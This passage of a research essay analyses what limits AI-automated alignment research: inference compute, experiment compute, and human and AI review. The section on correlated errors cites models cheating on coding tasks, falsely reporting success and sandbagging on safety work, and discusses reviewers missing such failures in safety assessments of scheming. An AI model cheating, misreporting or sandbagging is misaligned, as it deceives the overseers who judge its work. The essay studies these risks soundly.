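Dean's speed of 430 tokens per second is further from current practice. Epoch AI found leading models running at 30 to 60 tokens per second for each user in spring 2026, about a tenth of that. His division of compute also looks doubtful. He forecasts that the share serving customers will fall to 13% by the end of 2027, but OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, a larger share than the year before. Anthropic is closer to the forecast, since less than a third of its compute served customers in the first half of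 2026.

The labs also seem to be running far fewer research agents than the forecast implies. Dean forecasts an average of 300,000 copies at work in the first quarter of 2027. In October 2026, the average OpenAI researcher used the equivalent of about two copies running around the clock. If OpenAI had 3,000 researchers, a number invented for this example, it would have been running about 6,000 copies, a fiftieth of the forecast. If use kept doubling every month, it would close that gap in about six months. But the comparison suggests that in autumn 2026, the labs were limited more by how many useful jobs people could give their agents than by how many copies the chips could run.

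### Copies, speed and thinking time

A lab can run the same model as many slow copies or as fewer fast ones. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it can use one reading to produce the next token for many copies at once. The chips also have to read each copy's own cache and do its arithmetic, and that work can't be shared. Epoch AI's idealised model of a GB200 rack serving Kimi K2.6 with short contexts, before it allows for real-world inefficiencies, gives these figures:

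| Copies on the rack | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 670,000 |
| 1,740 | 380 | 670,000 |
| 17,400 | 38 | 670,000 |

Adding copies slows the others only slightly until the rack is running about 870, because all the copies share each read of the weights. Beyond that point, the rack's arithmetic capacity is fully used, so doubling the number of copies halves the speed of each.

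Measurements on GB300s show the same thing. According to Forkast, a megawatt of these chips supports 91,507 agents at 20 tokens per second each. NVIDIA's figure is 61,400 agents at 30 tokens per second. Both come to a total of about 1.8 million tokens per second, so in this range a lab that wants its agents to run 50% faster can run only two-thirds as many.

Very high speeds reduce the fleet's total output much more than that. Dean calculates two extremes for a thousand of his imagined inference chips and a model with 10 trillion parameters. With one instance of the model on each chip, the fleet could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. With each instance spread over ten chips and serving only ten copies, it could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy in the second setup is 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer copies, so the fleet produces about a fifteenth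 as many tokens in total.

Running fewer, faster copies suits some research better than others. An agent waiting half an hour for a training run gains almost nothing from thinking faster. Speed helps more with a long argument in which each step depends on the one before, because an agent working through it can't use a thousand helpers but would finish 30 times sooner if it thought 30 times faster. Conceptual alignment research probably has more of this sequential work, so a lab might sensibly run slow copies for experiments and a few fast ones for theory.

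The lab also has to choose how much inference to spend on each task. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, that companies increasingly improve their models' results by letting them think for longer. If a model needs 100 times as much inference per task to reach a given standard, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies at the same speed, or the same number of copies at 1% of the speed. Either way, the fleet does 1% as much work. If the speed stayed the same, the 42,500 copies from the money estimate would become 425.

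Inference compute could matter most when AI systems first become good enough to do alignment research. Ord argues that if that ability comes from long thinking, the first human-level systems might cost more than human labour. He sees this as an advantage because such systems could be available for safety research before they have transformed society. But a lab would have few of them, and its capability researchers would want them too.

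A hundredfold increase in inference can apply to only some tasks. If 1% of tasks need 100 times the usual amount and the rest need no more than usual, average use roughly doubles, and the lab loses half of its copies instead of 99%. Labs may also be able to train a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning. Ord says DeepMind did this repeatedly with AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing system, but thinks it is unclear whether the method will work for language models.

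### What a thousand copies are worth

All of these estimates count copies, and a lab wants to know how much research it will get. Many calculations treat the two as proportional. An analysis by Epoch AI of models that a company trains once and runs many times assumes that

output ∝ I × Tᶜ

where I is the compute that runs the model, T is the compute that trained it, and c is around 1. Doubling I means running twice as many copies, which doubles output. Doubling T as well makes each copy more productive, so output quadruples. The assumption about copies is a starting point of the analysis rather than a finding, and Epoch AI lists it among the unrealistic features of its model of an AI-run economy.

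There is a plausible case that research output could grow in proportion to the number of copies, because a thousand copies can work on a thousand different questions, as a thousand employees would. Asking a model the same question a thousand times would not make the answer a thousand times better. Copies also don't decline in quality as their number grows, whereas a lab hiring its thousandth alignment researcher has already hired the best candidates. And if one copy finds a better way to do something, the others can start using it at once.

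However, copies have the same training and much the same taste. If a thousand copies each choose one of a thousand promising ideas at random, some will choose the same idea, and together they will try about 632 different ones. If they all prefer the same 50 ideas, they will try at most 50. This duplication is fairly easy to fix. A program can assign each copy a different idea, and vague hints were enough to keep Anthropic's nine agents from converging in the April experiment.

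Shared blind spots are harder to fix, because no copy can catch what all of them miss. Suppose a model can't solve 30% of the problems in a field, however long it tries, and has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of the rest. A thousand attempts at each problem would solve almost all of the 70%, and a million more would add almost nothing. Five models that each failed on an independent 30% could together solve over 99% of the problems. Real models share much of their training data and many of their methods, so their failures would overlap more than this. But a lab with spare chips might still gain more by running several different models than by running more copies of its best one.

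People duplicate each other's work and share blind spots too, so the fair comparison is between a thousand copies and a thousand people. Economists often describe duplication in research by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. Suppose that n people produce n^0.75 times as much as one person, that n copies produce n^0.5 times as much as one copy, and that a single copy is as good as a single person. The exponents are invented. A thousand copies would then be worth

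1,000^(0.5/0.75) = 100 people

and 42,500 copies would be worth about 1,200. The more copies a lab ran, the worse the exchange rate would become. If the two exponents were the same, a thousand copies would be worth a thousand people, whatever the exponent was.

Nobody has measured these exponents for AI researchers. Dean expects diminishing returns to push labs toward fewer, faster copies in 2028, but this is a guess about systems near what he calls the limits of intelligence. Returns probably depend more on whether the copies have separate problems to work on than on how similar they are. Chen and colleagues used five copies per problem. At that ratio, 42,500 copies would need 8,500 well-defined problems at once.

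## Compute for experiments as a competing limit

If a lab used all of its 85,000 H100-equivalents to run 42,500 agents, it would have none left for experiments to test the agents' ideas. Compute for experiments might therefore limit the lab's research long before the number of agents does.

Compute for experiments is more likely to be the limit when the experiments are large. A researcher who kept 2,000 chips busy all year at $2 per chip-hour would spend about $35 million, a thousand times the cost of running an agent all year at $4 an hour (about $35,000). But in Anthropic's August study, testing a method took half an hour on one chip, which costs about $1, the same as fifteen minutes of an agent's time.

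### What alignment experiments cost

The table compares five kinds of alignment work. The small-model example comes from a real study, and the others are invented but plausible. The costs assume $2 per chip-hour and $10 per million tokens.

| Kind of work | Example of one experiment | Cost | Agent-hours for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-model training | One chip for half an hour | $1 | ¼ |
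| Prompting study | 10,000 answers of 300 tokens each | $30 | 7.5 |
| Behavioural audit | 200 conversations of 50,000 tokens each, including the auditor and judge | $100 | 25 |
| Interpretability | Eight chips for a day | $384 | 96 |
| Large-model training | 2,000 chips for a week | $672,000 | 168,000 |

Training a tiny model can take less compute than prompting a large one many times. Interpretability could go almost anywhere in the table. Recording a model's internal activity takes little more compute than running the model, but training a separate tool to interpret that activity can occupy many chips for days.

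The number of experiments matters as much as their size. In the August study, five copies tried about 150 methods per flaw in 240 agent-hours. Training the models cost roughly $150 and running the agents cost $960, so experiments made up about 14% of the total, excluding the cost of testing the trained models.

METR (2026) found the opposite when it had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. A training run takes less than two minutes, but experiments accounted for about 70 to 90% of the cost of most agents' work. METR gave the agents continuous access to four servers of H100 chips, and they ran many tests. It thinks a better setup would have cut the cost significantly but probably wouldn't have improved the agents' best results. So experiments can take most of the budget even when a shortage of them isn't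 what limits the agents.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

A lab that is short of chips can have its researchers think harder about which experiments to run. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising lab increases its compute per researcher when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If K is experiment compute, H is research labour, r is the price of compute and w is the wage, then

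σ = d ln(K/H) / d ln(w/r)

If wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab that responds by using four times as much compute per researcher has a σ of 2, and a lab that keeps the same ratio has a σ of 0. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In the earlier model of a laboratory, σ was 0 in the version with perfect complements and 1 in the version with the geometric mean.

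The usual formula for research output with a constant σ is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and γ is the weight on compute. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative and H^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Output can then never exceed γ^(1/ρ) × K, however many researchers the lab adds. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same experiment compute, if both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

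| σ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.61 | 1.4× | 2.7× | 3× |
| 0.83 | 1.4× | 6× | 32× |
| 1 | 1.4× | 10× | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.5× | 35× | No limit |

The value of σ greatly affects what a lab gains by multiplying its labour by a hundred, but hardly affects what it gains by doubling its labour unless σ is close to zero.

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to the row for 0.83, and puts the maximum speed-up at about 30 times. The maximum is very sensitive to the weights. If compute had a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, unlimited labour would speed research up only 7.6 times.

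### Two estimates that disagree

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared each company's research compute per employee with its wages relative to the price of compute. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Their second version counts how many experiments near the size of the best current models a lab can run, instead of measuring raw compute. The reason is that as the best models grow, a lab may have to run larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

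The same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, and a lab responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. Measured in raw compute, σ is 2. But if a useful experiment now also takes 100 times as much compute, each experiment costs ten times as much as before and the lab runs the same number per researcher, so σ is 0 when measured in experiments.

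Neither estimate is solid, because both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the wages and chip prices are partly guesswork. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way, their first estimate fell to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, which by their definition makes compute and labour complements.

The second estimate has a worse problem. It had almost no data on research compute to draw on, so it assumes that research compute was always a third of training compute. This is close to assuming the answer, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The paper acknowledges that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot. The ratio is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh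 You that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and 90% to experiments.

Later work hasn't settled the question. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate a slightly different quantity, the percentage by which research output rises when compute rises by 1%. They get 0.67, because they guess that labs spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute and assume that labs divide this money efficiently. If labour accounts for the remaining third and σ is 1, doubling experiment compute raises output by 59% and doubling labour raises it by 26%.

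A guess by DeepMind researcher Sholto Douglas is close to this. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, he said on a podcast that Google's Gemini programme might go five times faster with ten times the compute, which implies an elasticity of 0.7.

Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They would like labs to give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, and suggest using AI labour to make the trial cheaper. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

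The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) leaves out experiment compute. Its σ of 0.61, taken from an economic model by Epoch AI, measures how well one research task can replace another.

All of this work concerns capability research, and alignment research may well differ. Raw compute seems the better measure for failures that researchers can study in small models, because those experiments don't need more compute when frontier models grow. The near-frontier measure is more realistic for failures that appear only in the largest models, where experimental design can't replace access to such a model.

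### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought put the question to five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024 and published their answers a year later. In the scenario they considered, a company replaces every employee with 30 AI copies, each as skilled as that person and able to think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labour. Its compute for experiments and training grows at the usual rate, and it gets the extra compute to run the copies for free. The scenario therefore rules out a shortage of inference compute and leaves open what would run short next.

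Most of the five named the time it takes to run experiments as a limit. One said that experiments at their company were already waiting for compute, so extra labour wouldn't speed things up enormously. Overall, they thought AI progress might go 2 to 20 times faster. The most cautious expected three years of progress to take two, and the most optimistic expected sixty years of progress to take three. If the output elasticity of labour is one-third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, 900 times the labour would make progress about 10 times faster, near the middle of this range.

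The researchers disagreed even more about how far better research could stretch the same compute. They considered several ways of doing it:

- **Avoiding bugs.** Estimates of how much faster experiments would finish ranged from 5% to five times. A broad definition of a bug includes an experiment that answers a misguided question, and one researcher thought that avoiding those would save a lot. Ordinary coding errors waste little compute in large runs, because people usually find them at a smaller scale first.
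- **Designing better experiments.** The low estimates were 10 to 15%, and the highest was five times. One researcher said that competent people already choose experiments well, and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do.
- **Running smaller experiments.** One researcher expected a gain of 5% and another a gain of ten times.
- **Setting better priorities across the company.** The range was from 5% to somewhere between 10 and 100 times, though the researcher who gave the high figure was very unsure of it.

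One argument for large gains is that a few experiments may be worth far more than the rest. Suppose one experiment in a hundred is worth 100 points and the others are worth 1 each. A hundred experiments then yield 199 points. If better judgement raised the share of valuable experiments to one in ten, a hundred experiments on the same chips would yield 1,090 points. Such an improvement depends on the "taste" that Leike found lacking in Anthropic's agents.

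Small experiments help only if their results hold for larger models. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on the two earlier models might have dropped one of the main methods for aligning models. AI researchers could reduce this risk by finding the smallest scale at which a test is still informative, but they would need some large experiments to find it.

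The interviews probably overstate how much experiment compute would limit alignment research, because a good deal of that research consists of fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further) and prompting. One researcher said that fine-tuning uses a small fraction of a lab's compute, and that a lack of talent limits it more than a lack of chips. Another point was that abundant labour could find better prompts without large experiments. The sample was also tiny and came from the interviewers' own professional networks.

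Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others, and more chips don't always shorten the wait. If each of twenty experiments depends on the previous one and takes a week, the project takes at least twenty weeks, however many copies of the AI system work on it. If each takes half an hour, the project could take ten hours. Ho and Whitfill argue that, for the same reason, even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't produce infinite AI progress in five minutes. A lab can work on other problems while it waits.

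### Whether a lab should run any copies

Inference Magazine goes further and says a lab should run "zero copies" of AI researchers if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers. It argues that the chips to run them would have to come from the lab's experiments, and that a shortage of compute for experiments already limits the lab's progress. For the same reason, the magazine suggests that it may not make sense for a lab to hire more people if they would take compute away from its best researchers.

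The argument is partly right, because a lab that already has more good proposals than it can test gains nothing from another of the same quality. An agent that offers only such proposals shouldn't get any experiment compute.

But an agent can be useful without having better ideas, because it can write code, watch training runs and stop the ones that are going wrong. A researcher with 2,000 chips spends $4,000 an hour on experiments, so an agent that prevents nine wasted hours a year pays for itself. The case for running no copies of an agent is weakest where experiments are most expensive, because a copy costs little by comparison.

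When experiments need little compute, running copies of the AI takes up a much larger share of the total, but labour is also more likely to be scarce. In the August study, tests took only half an hour, so there was plenty of work for agents even though their ideas were not clearly better than people's.

Inference Magazine expects help with coding to matter little because it suspects that writing experiments is a small fraction of a researcher's job. Owen's interviewees said the opposite. The magazine was writing in early 2025, when running an advanced reasoning model on one puzzle could cost thousands of dollars, and it concedes that cheap inference would mean faster progress. OpenAI has since gone against the magazine's advice. It reported in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown a hundredfold in six months.

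A thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* also counts against the claim. It imagines a company with as much compute as a normal AI lab but a fifth as many employees, who work 50 times more slowly and the best of whom are less able. Anyone who thinks this company would make much less progress should also expect a normal lab to make much more progress with many fast AI researchers. The essay allows that the two cases might not be symmetrical, for instance if today's labs have just enough people to make good use of their chips. That would be quite a coincidence, although labs do try to hire up to that point.

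### Dividing a safety budget

A safety team with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on agents and how much on their experiments. Let a be the spending on agents, e the spending on experiments, B the total budget and R the research output. Moving a dollar from experiments to agents gains ∂R/∂a and loses ∂R/∂e. If the gain is larger than the loss, the team should move the dollar, and if it is smaller, the team should move a dollar the other way. At the best split, the two are equal:

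∂R/∂a = ∂R/∂e, with a + e = B

Suppose that R = a^α × e^β. Then ∂R/∂a is αR/a and ∂R/∂e is βR/e. Setting them equal gives a/e = α/β, so the best share for agents is

a/B = α / (α + β)

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general version of this result. If a firm minimises its costs and doubling every input doubles its output, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. With Ho and Whitfill's figures and agents doing all the research labour, a third of the budget should go to agents. If each copy occupies two H100-equivalents, as in the earlier estimate at $4 an hour, a fleet of 85,000 chips would run about 14,000 copies and leave four chips for each copy's experiments.

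These elasticities come from capability research, mostly by people, and a safety team may need a very different split. If a kind of research keeps k chips busy with experiments for every copy at work, and the team can't change that ratio, then

copies = 85,000 / (2 + k)

In the August study, k, the number of chips each copy needs for experiments, was about 0.3, so the fleet could support 37,000 copies doing that kind of work. It could support 14,000 copies if k were 4, and 42 if k were 2,000.

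The formula also shows the effect of more efficient inference. If each copy needed a fifth of a chip for inference instead of two chips, the fleet could support about 166,000 copies doing work like the August study, more than four times as many as before. With four chips per copy for experiments, the number would rise by 43%, to about 20,000. With 2,000 chips per copy for experiments, it would stay at 42, and the team would have to find smaller experiments or get more chips.

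## Human judgement and checking as a competing limit

Cheaper inference and smaller experiments would both give a lab more results, but somebody has to decide what the results mean. A common objection to automated alignment research is that the hard parts are choosing a question worth answering and knowing whether the answer is right, rather than running experiments. On this view, running more copies of an AI system doesn't help with the hard parts.

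### The speed-up bound

Suppose agents take over a fraction a of the hours in a research project and do that part s times as fast as people did, while the rest stays at human speed. The project then takes (1 − a) + a/s of its original time, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

However fast the agents become, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − a). If agents do 80% of the work, research goes at most 5 times as fast, and if they do 95%, at most 20 times. In computing, this limit is called Amdahl's law. The last column of the table covers the case where the human part also takes twice as long as before, for instance because agents' results are harder to judge.

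| Share of the work agents do | Agents 10 times as fast | Unlimited speed | Unlimited speed, human part takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× | 1× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 5× | 2.5× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 20× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 100× | 50× |

Running more copies in parallel raises s, so inference compute can move a lab from the second column towards the third, but not past it. The bound assumes a fixed number of people, who reach it only if they spend all their time on what the agents can't do. A researcher who used to judge results one day a week would have to judge them all week. The lab can raise the bound by hiring more people to judge results, but those people were already in short supply.

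Near the top of the range, small differences in the value of a change the bound a great deal. The Decoder reports Anthropic's view that people need to make only a single-digit percentage of decisions, the ones about direction, even if Claude never develops good research taste. If that were also their share of the hours, the bound would lie between 11 and 100. But people's share of the decisions may differ from their share of the hours, and they do more than set direction. At OpenAI, a person stepped in during more than half of the longer tasks that agents completed. Epoch AI's ratings of more than sixty research tasks don't give a value for a either, because they don't weight each task by the time it takes.

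The formula also uses a fixed amount of human judgement per project, which is sometimes too high. A researcher with time for only one experiment has to choose carefully among ten ideas. If agents test all ten, she can skip most of the choosing and look at the idea that did best, provided she can trust the method used to pick it.

### Scores, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they ask whether a metric improved. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was informative, whether an interpretation fits the data, and what that interpretation predicts. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, without learning the answer afterwards. His main examples of conceptual research are philosophy and forecasting the distant future, and in alignment he includes threat models, overall strategies and much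 of the work on safety cases.

He calls research conceptual based on how people check it, regardless of how it was produced. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a weak one with conceptual research, where experts disagree for decades. He therefore expects agents to do well at empirical alignment research, which resembles biology with much faster experiments. In the bound, a could be close to 1 where a program does the scoring and quite low where someone has to spend a week checking whether an argument holds.

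Checking an agent's work may also take longer than checking a colleague's. Carlsmith separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it, and people normally do both. A detective, for example, is more likely to believe a detailed alibi from a suspect who couldn't easily have invented it. A reviewer usually knows that a colleague was trying to get the right answer, but she knows less about what an agent was trying to do, so she has to rely more on the work itself.

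He proposes to automate empirical research first and use it to improve the evaluation of everything else. A lab could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. It could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. This would turn compute into better judgement, contrary to the simple objection. But every such test needs a known answer, and the lab wants to use the method on questions that don't have one.

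### Ten papers with the same flaw

Bowkis and colleagues worry more that reviewers will approve the wrong thing than that they will be slow. In the programme they describe, people and agents combine their research into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). This takes two kinds of judgement that people often get wrong. One is deciding how much a result such as an honesty test reveals about a very capable system's alignment, which nobody can measure directly. The other is combining many findings whose errors may be related.

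Their example is ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance that the model is scheming starts at 50%. A safe model passes every paper's test, and a scheming model passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability 1/1,024, so after ten passes the estimated risk of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

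Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes every test. Its chance of passing all ten tests is then about 10%, and the risk is 9%, about ninety times higher than before. If a lab spent its inference on a hundred more papers based on the same theory, the risk would stay at 9%. One paper with an equally good test that didn't depend on the theory would cut it to about 5%.

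People make correlated mistakes too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Bowkis and colleagues think agents' errors will be harder to find than people's, for several reasons. Copies of an agent share weights and training data. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. And reviewers with a huge number of papers to read will hurry.

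There is little direct evidence for this. The paper cites findings that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These findings show that agents misreport their work, but evaluators noticed, so they don't show that reviewers miss it. A prediction that errors will go undetected is hard to confirm almost by definition. The argument relies more on the stakes. Experiments eventually corrected the physicists, whereas an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

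One remedy they suggest would use inference to save reviewing time. An agent would replace a large body of research with a few new studies meant to carry the same information, and a second agent would test the replacement by trying to predict the original conclusions from it. People would have less to read and fewer hidden connections to work out. But if the original papers shared a false assumption, the replacement could make the same assumption and still pass the test.

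### Organisations as the limit

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, places the problem in organisations rather than in their individual reviewers. It argues that structural barriers are the main limit on alignment research, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. The paper criticises what it calls the "big" version of the plan, which assumes that the abilities of AI systems are the limit, so that the research will speed up as the systems become more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters infer from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

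A maximum speed-up of 5 would fit 2.5 to 5 years of research at the old pace into the critical period, and a maximum of 20 would fit 10 to 20 years. If a company also needed two months to review each major result before building on it, it could complete three rounds of research in six months, however many AI copies it ran.

OpenAI's Superalignment team faced an institutional limit, since the company had the chips but its leaders refused to give them to the team. The paper's difficulty is that the same companies are absorbing a great deal of AI labour in capability research, so whatever slows alignment would have to be specific to alignment. It might be, because a better benchmark score is often enough to justify a capability change, while deciding that a model is safe requires people with the authority and independence to say no. A company can create posts for such people in advance, but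 not by buying inference.

### Turning vague problems into scored ones

The most practical reply is to turn as much alignment research as possible into "number go up" work. Chen and colleagues did this by choosing failures with public benchmarks. They argue that this avoids part of the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe, because researchers can judge a fix by its benchmark score rather than rely on a fallible reviewer. Making the benchmark still requires human judgement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are only proxies for how a deployed model would behave, and that they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

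The pseudonymous writer frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls for a large benchmark of safety research. It would show which models are good at which safety tasks and give the labs a public ranking to compete on. Existing benchmarks are small or narrow, such as AuditBench, which covers alignment audits. Commercial benchmarks have begun to include alignment. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, list it among eleven domains covered by 206 tasks. If the domains were equal in size, fewer than 20 of those tasks would be about alignment.

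Such a benchmark could also help detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. If a model holds back on alignment work, running more copies of it increases the shortfall as well as the output.

People still have to choose the metrics, as frmsaul accepts, and that work grows with the number of copies. In the August study, five copies worked on each flaw for up to 48 hours. Suppose a person needs 20 hours to define a new problem and to find and check its benchmarks. Ten people could then prepare 20 problems a week, enough to keep about 29 copies busy. Keeping the 42,500 copies from the earlier estimate busy would take about 15,000 people. The 20 hours is a guess, but even at two hours per problem, ten people could keep fewer than 300 copies busy.

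A lab could reduce this work by leaving copies on a problem for longer, though with diminishing returns, or by having agents write the benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in an agent's metric would then spread to all the research that optimises for that metric. Chen and colleagues add that benchmarks must be curated again as models outgrow them, so the human work recurs.

Once there is a good way to score results, software can replace some of the human judgement about where to look next. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that separate runs of the same research agent often got stuck at very different scores, even with much more compute. Its remedy periodically splits the agent into parallel runs that keep the files but start a fresh conversation, then continues from whichever run scores highest, so no human supervisor has to tell the agent to start afresh. Across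 13 tasks and with the same compute, this beat picking the best of several separate runs by 44%.

### AI reviewers and shared errors

A lab could also use inference for the checking, since an agent's hour costs much less than a reviewer's. Carlsmith lists several ways to do this. Agents could split an evaluation into smaller questions, debate each other in front of a human judge, or learn to imitate human verdicts. He doubts that these methods always work, since a large team of untrained crowd workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory even with AIs debating it.

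So far, AI reviewers seem to do best when they can run code. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. The agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code, though they produced few new ideas. Most of the experiments used small open models so that every result could be checked by running code. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer can't be trusted in isolation, and reports that a review with access to the artifacts behind a paper exposed three kinds of failure. It also concludes that compute was not the bottleneck for its agents.

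Acceptance by human reviewers is not yet strong evidence of a paper's quality either. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents a system that writes papers and reviews them. One of the system's papers passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop, but the workshop accepts 70% of submissions. Clune warns that such systems could overwhelm human reviewers.

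Reviewing an experiment by rerunning it uses experiment compute as well as inference compute. A lab can easily repeat small experiments, but it would probably have to review the largest ones by reading, which AI reviewers are weaker at.

The more basic problem arises when the author and the reviewer are copies of one model. Suppose agents write 1,000 papers, of which 300 are unsound, and one AI reviewer catches 80% of the unsound papers and misses 60. If reviewers missed papers independently, three of them would together miss only two or three. But if 30 of those 60 papers contain mistakes that no copy of the model can detect, all 30 would get past three reviewers, or even a hundred.

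The reviewer may do worse in practice than it did in testing. It would have caught 80% of the original 300 unsound papers. But if the author has already checked its own work as well as the reviewer could, only 60 of those papers reach the reviewer, and in half of them neither can see the mistake. The reviewer then catches about 27 of the 60, or 44%. Tests that plant random mistakes would not reveal this drop. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further bias in Epoch AI's own trials, where models preferred their own output to better work by people.

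A lab can address shared errors by using reviewers from a different model family, or by having people check a random sample. In the example, about 4% of the papers that pass review are unsound, so a person who carefully checked 100 of them would find about four. The sample needn't grow with the number of papers, so the speed-up bound doesn't apply if the lab only needs to know its average error rate. But a safety case may depend on one particular paper, which the sample probably won't include.

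### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Difficulty evaluating research slows capability work too, so companies have a commercial reason to solve it, but Carlsmith worries that they may solve it too late. They could train AI systems on tasks with clear metrics until their skills carried over to work that is harder to measure, but by then the systems might be much more dangerous. Meanwhile, the pace of capability research gives some evidence of how much AI labour can achieve while people still judge the results.

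The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

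The estimate is fragile because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't see how it looked for bottlenecks or what it would have counted as one. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

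Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in labour. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better software. If each contributed half of the earlier growth and compute keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better software requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling its pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a smaller contribution from AI and gets 4 to 9 times, then raises this to perhaps 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

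The speed-up bound implies that a tenfold gain in labour requires agents to do at least 90% of the work that people used to do. If labour matters less than Cotra assumes, the required share is even higher. If labour's weight is one-third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, making software improve two to three times as fast takes 8 to 27 times the labour.

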